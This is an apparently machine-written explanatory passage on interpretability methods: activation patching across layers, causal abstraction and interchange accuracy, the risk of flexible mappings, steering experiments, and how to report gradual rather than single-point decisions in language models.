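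At layer 4, the probe does no better than the classifier given only the words, so we learn nothing about a decision. At layer 10, the probe can decode information about the answer that the classifier cannot get from the words. But swapping the activation has almost no effect, so we have no evidence that the model uses this information.

The activation at layer 14 determines which question the model answers. It does not yet determine the answer, because the model still takes the answer from the recipient's list and responds to changes in the ages.

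The average effect at layer 17 has two possible explanations. The activation may have half control over the answer on every prompt, or full control on half the prompts and none on the rest. To find out which is true, we would plot the logit difference across layers separately for each pair of prompts.

By layer 20, the output follows the donor's answer and the ages have lost nearly all their influence. Control of the answer therefore passed to the last position between layers 14 and 20. The result at layer 24 adds no evidence, because the architecture guarantees it.

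To report a single layer, we could choose the first one at which "Eve" makes up at least half the answers. That is layer 17 in this sample, but if we resampled the prompts, we would choose layer 17 only about half the time and a later layer otherwise. With 20 pairs instead of 400, the 95% interval for the 50% result at layer 17 would run from about 30% to 70%, and the choice of layer would be even less certain.

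Even the result at layer 20 doesn't show where the model compared the ages. The model could have compared them while reading the list and attached "youngest" and "oldest" to the right names, so that the last position only had to retrieve one of those names. Changing the ages would still change the answer until the last position had retrieved the name. To find the comparison, we would need to patch positions within the list, using donors in which a person's age and rank vary separately.

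### Matching a whole algorithm

A stricter standard requires the network to behave like a particular algorithm at every intermediate step. Geiger and colleagues developed the causal abstraction framework to test this. Researchers write down an algorithm, match each of its variables to part of the network's activations, and swap these parts between runs. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps where the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

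Suppose the proposed algorithm for a + b + c first computes s = a + b and then adds c. The recipient prompt is 3 + 4 + 2 (answer 9) and the donor prompt is 8 + 3 + 1 (answer 12). If we replace only the recipient's s with the donor's, the algorithm predicts 11 + 2 = 13. A network that prints 13 has combined the donor's intermediate result with the recipient's remaining number, which is better evidence for the proposed algorithm than if the network had copied the donor's answer.

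According to Wu and colleagues, an interchange accuracy of 100% means that the algorithm faithfully describes the network's behaviour under the swaps tested. Accuracy is usually lower in practice, and they cite values of around 85% for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task.

The main objection is that researchers can get a high score by choosing a flexible enough mapping between the algorithm and the activations. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction becomes vacuous when this mapping is unrestricted.

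A mapping can create an intermediate result that the activation doesn't contain. Suppose a network is adding 3, 4 and 2, and an activation stores the 3 and the 4 separately, before anything has been added. We choose the direction halfway between the axes that store these two numbers and replace the component along it with the donor's. The donor's first two numbers add up to 11 instead of 7, so each of the recipient's rises by 2. The later layers then add 5, 6 and 2 and print 13, as predicted by an algorithm that adds the first two numbers first. The mapping therefore has perfect interchange accuracy, although the activation held no sum. If the activation also stored the third number separately, we could get the same score for an algorithm that starts by adding the second and third numbers.

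Doing this with multiplication requires a nonlinear mapping. Suppose the task is a × b + c, the recipient is 3 × 4 + 2 and the donor is 5 × 6 + 1. The mapping multiplies a and b itself, much as a probe can do a sum, and describes the recipient's activation by the pair (a × b, b) instead of (a, b). We replace the product 12 with the donor's 30 and keep b at 4, so translating back gives a = 30 / 4 = 7.5. If the later layers can multiply any two stored numbers, they compute 7.5 × 4 + 2 and output 32, again as predicted.

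Restricting researchers to linear mappings helps, but the sum shows that it isn't enough. Sutter and colleagues also observed that a linear mapping's interchange accuracy sometimes exceeds the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests the mapping may itself have learned part of the task. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the CausalGym benchmark reports that DAS finds causal effects even in newly initialised models. An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline, as is patching the whole activation.

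Interchange accuracy is most convincing when researchers choose the algorithm and a simple mapping in advance, test them on new inputs, and show that rival algorithms score worse. Even then, it supports only a description of how the network gets its answer. To locate a decision, researchers must also show that the same mapping fails at earlier places.

### When there is no single point

A model may have no single decision point. Suppose the logit difference between "yes" and "no" starts at −3, and each of ten layers raises it by 0.6. The preferred answer changes from "no" to "yes" midway through the model, and the final difference is 3. Removing any one layer lowers the final difference to 2.4, so the answer is still "yes". No single layer is necessary, and the layer where the preference changes contributes no more than any other.

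The crossing point also depends on the starting value. If another prompt starts at −1 and the layers make the same contributions, the preference changes at the second layer. A researcher looking for the first "yes" would then report a much earlier decision, even though the computation in the layers is the same.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) provides some evidence that steering does not cause an early decision that then persists on its own. The researchers added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, leaving in place any other changes it had caused. If the model had made an early decision based on the vector, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases with a clear steering effect, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. Much of the effect first survived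 when the subtraction was at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

The original vector therefore remained important over many layers. But this doesn't show that the models' ordinary decisions are equally gradual, because the researchers added the vector themselves. Subtracting it late could also have pushed the activations in the opposite direction if the layers in between had already used up or cancelled part of it.

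Some outputs vary along a scale instead of settling on one answer. In *Stories in Space*, the happiness rating is the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability of each and rescaled to between 0 and 1. In one story, the rating drops when a boy falls into a hole and rises after he frees some trapped creatures. A linear probe at layer 9 predicted such emotion ratings with a typical error of 0.09. It makes sense to ask which sentences changed the rating and by how much, but there is no reason to expect a single sentence to determine it.

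A gradual change in the average doesn't rule out sudden decisions, however. If half the prompts switch completely at layer 10 and half at layer 20, the average stays at 50% between those layers and looks like a slow transition. Researchers have to look at individual prompts, or individual chains of thought as Scalena and colleagues did, before they can call a decision sudden or gradual.

When no single layer stands out, researchers can report a range. They might choose thresholds in advance and report, for example, the range from the last layer where patching has less than 10% of its full effect to the first where it has more than 90%. In the example with the three ages, the hand-off would start no earlier than layer 14 and end by layer 20. The report should include an interval for each end of the range and the number of prompts that fall outside it.

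A curve contains more information than a single decision point. For each position, it would show the patching effect after every layer, with uncertainty bands and separate lines for a sample of prompts. A second curve could show how the answer changes as researchers remove more layers or heads together, which would help reveal backup components. For written reasoning, the equivalent is the distribution of final answers after each sentence. These curves can show a sharp transition where there is one, without assigning a single decision point to an output that changes gradually.
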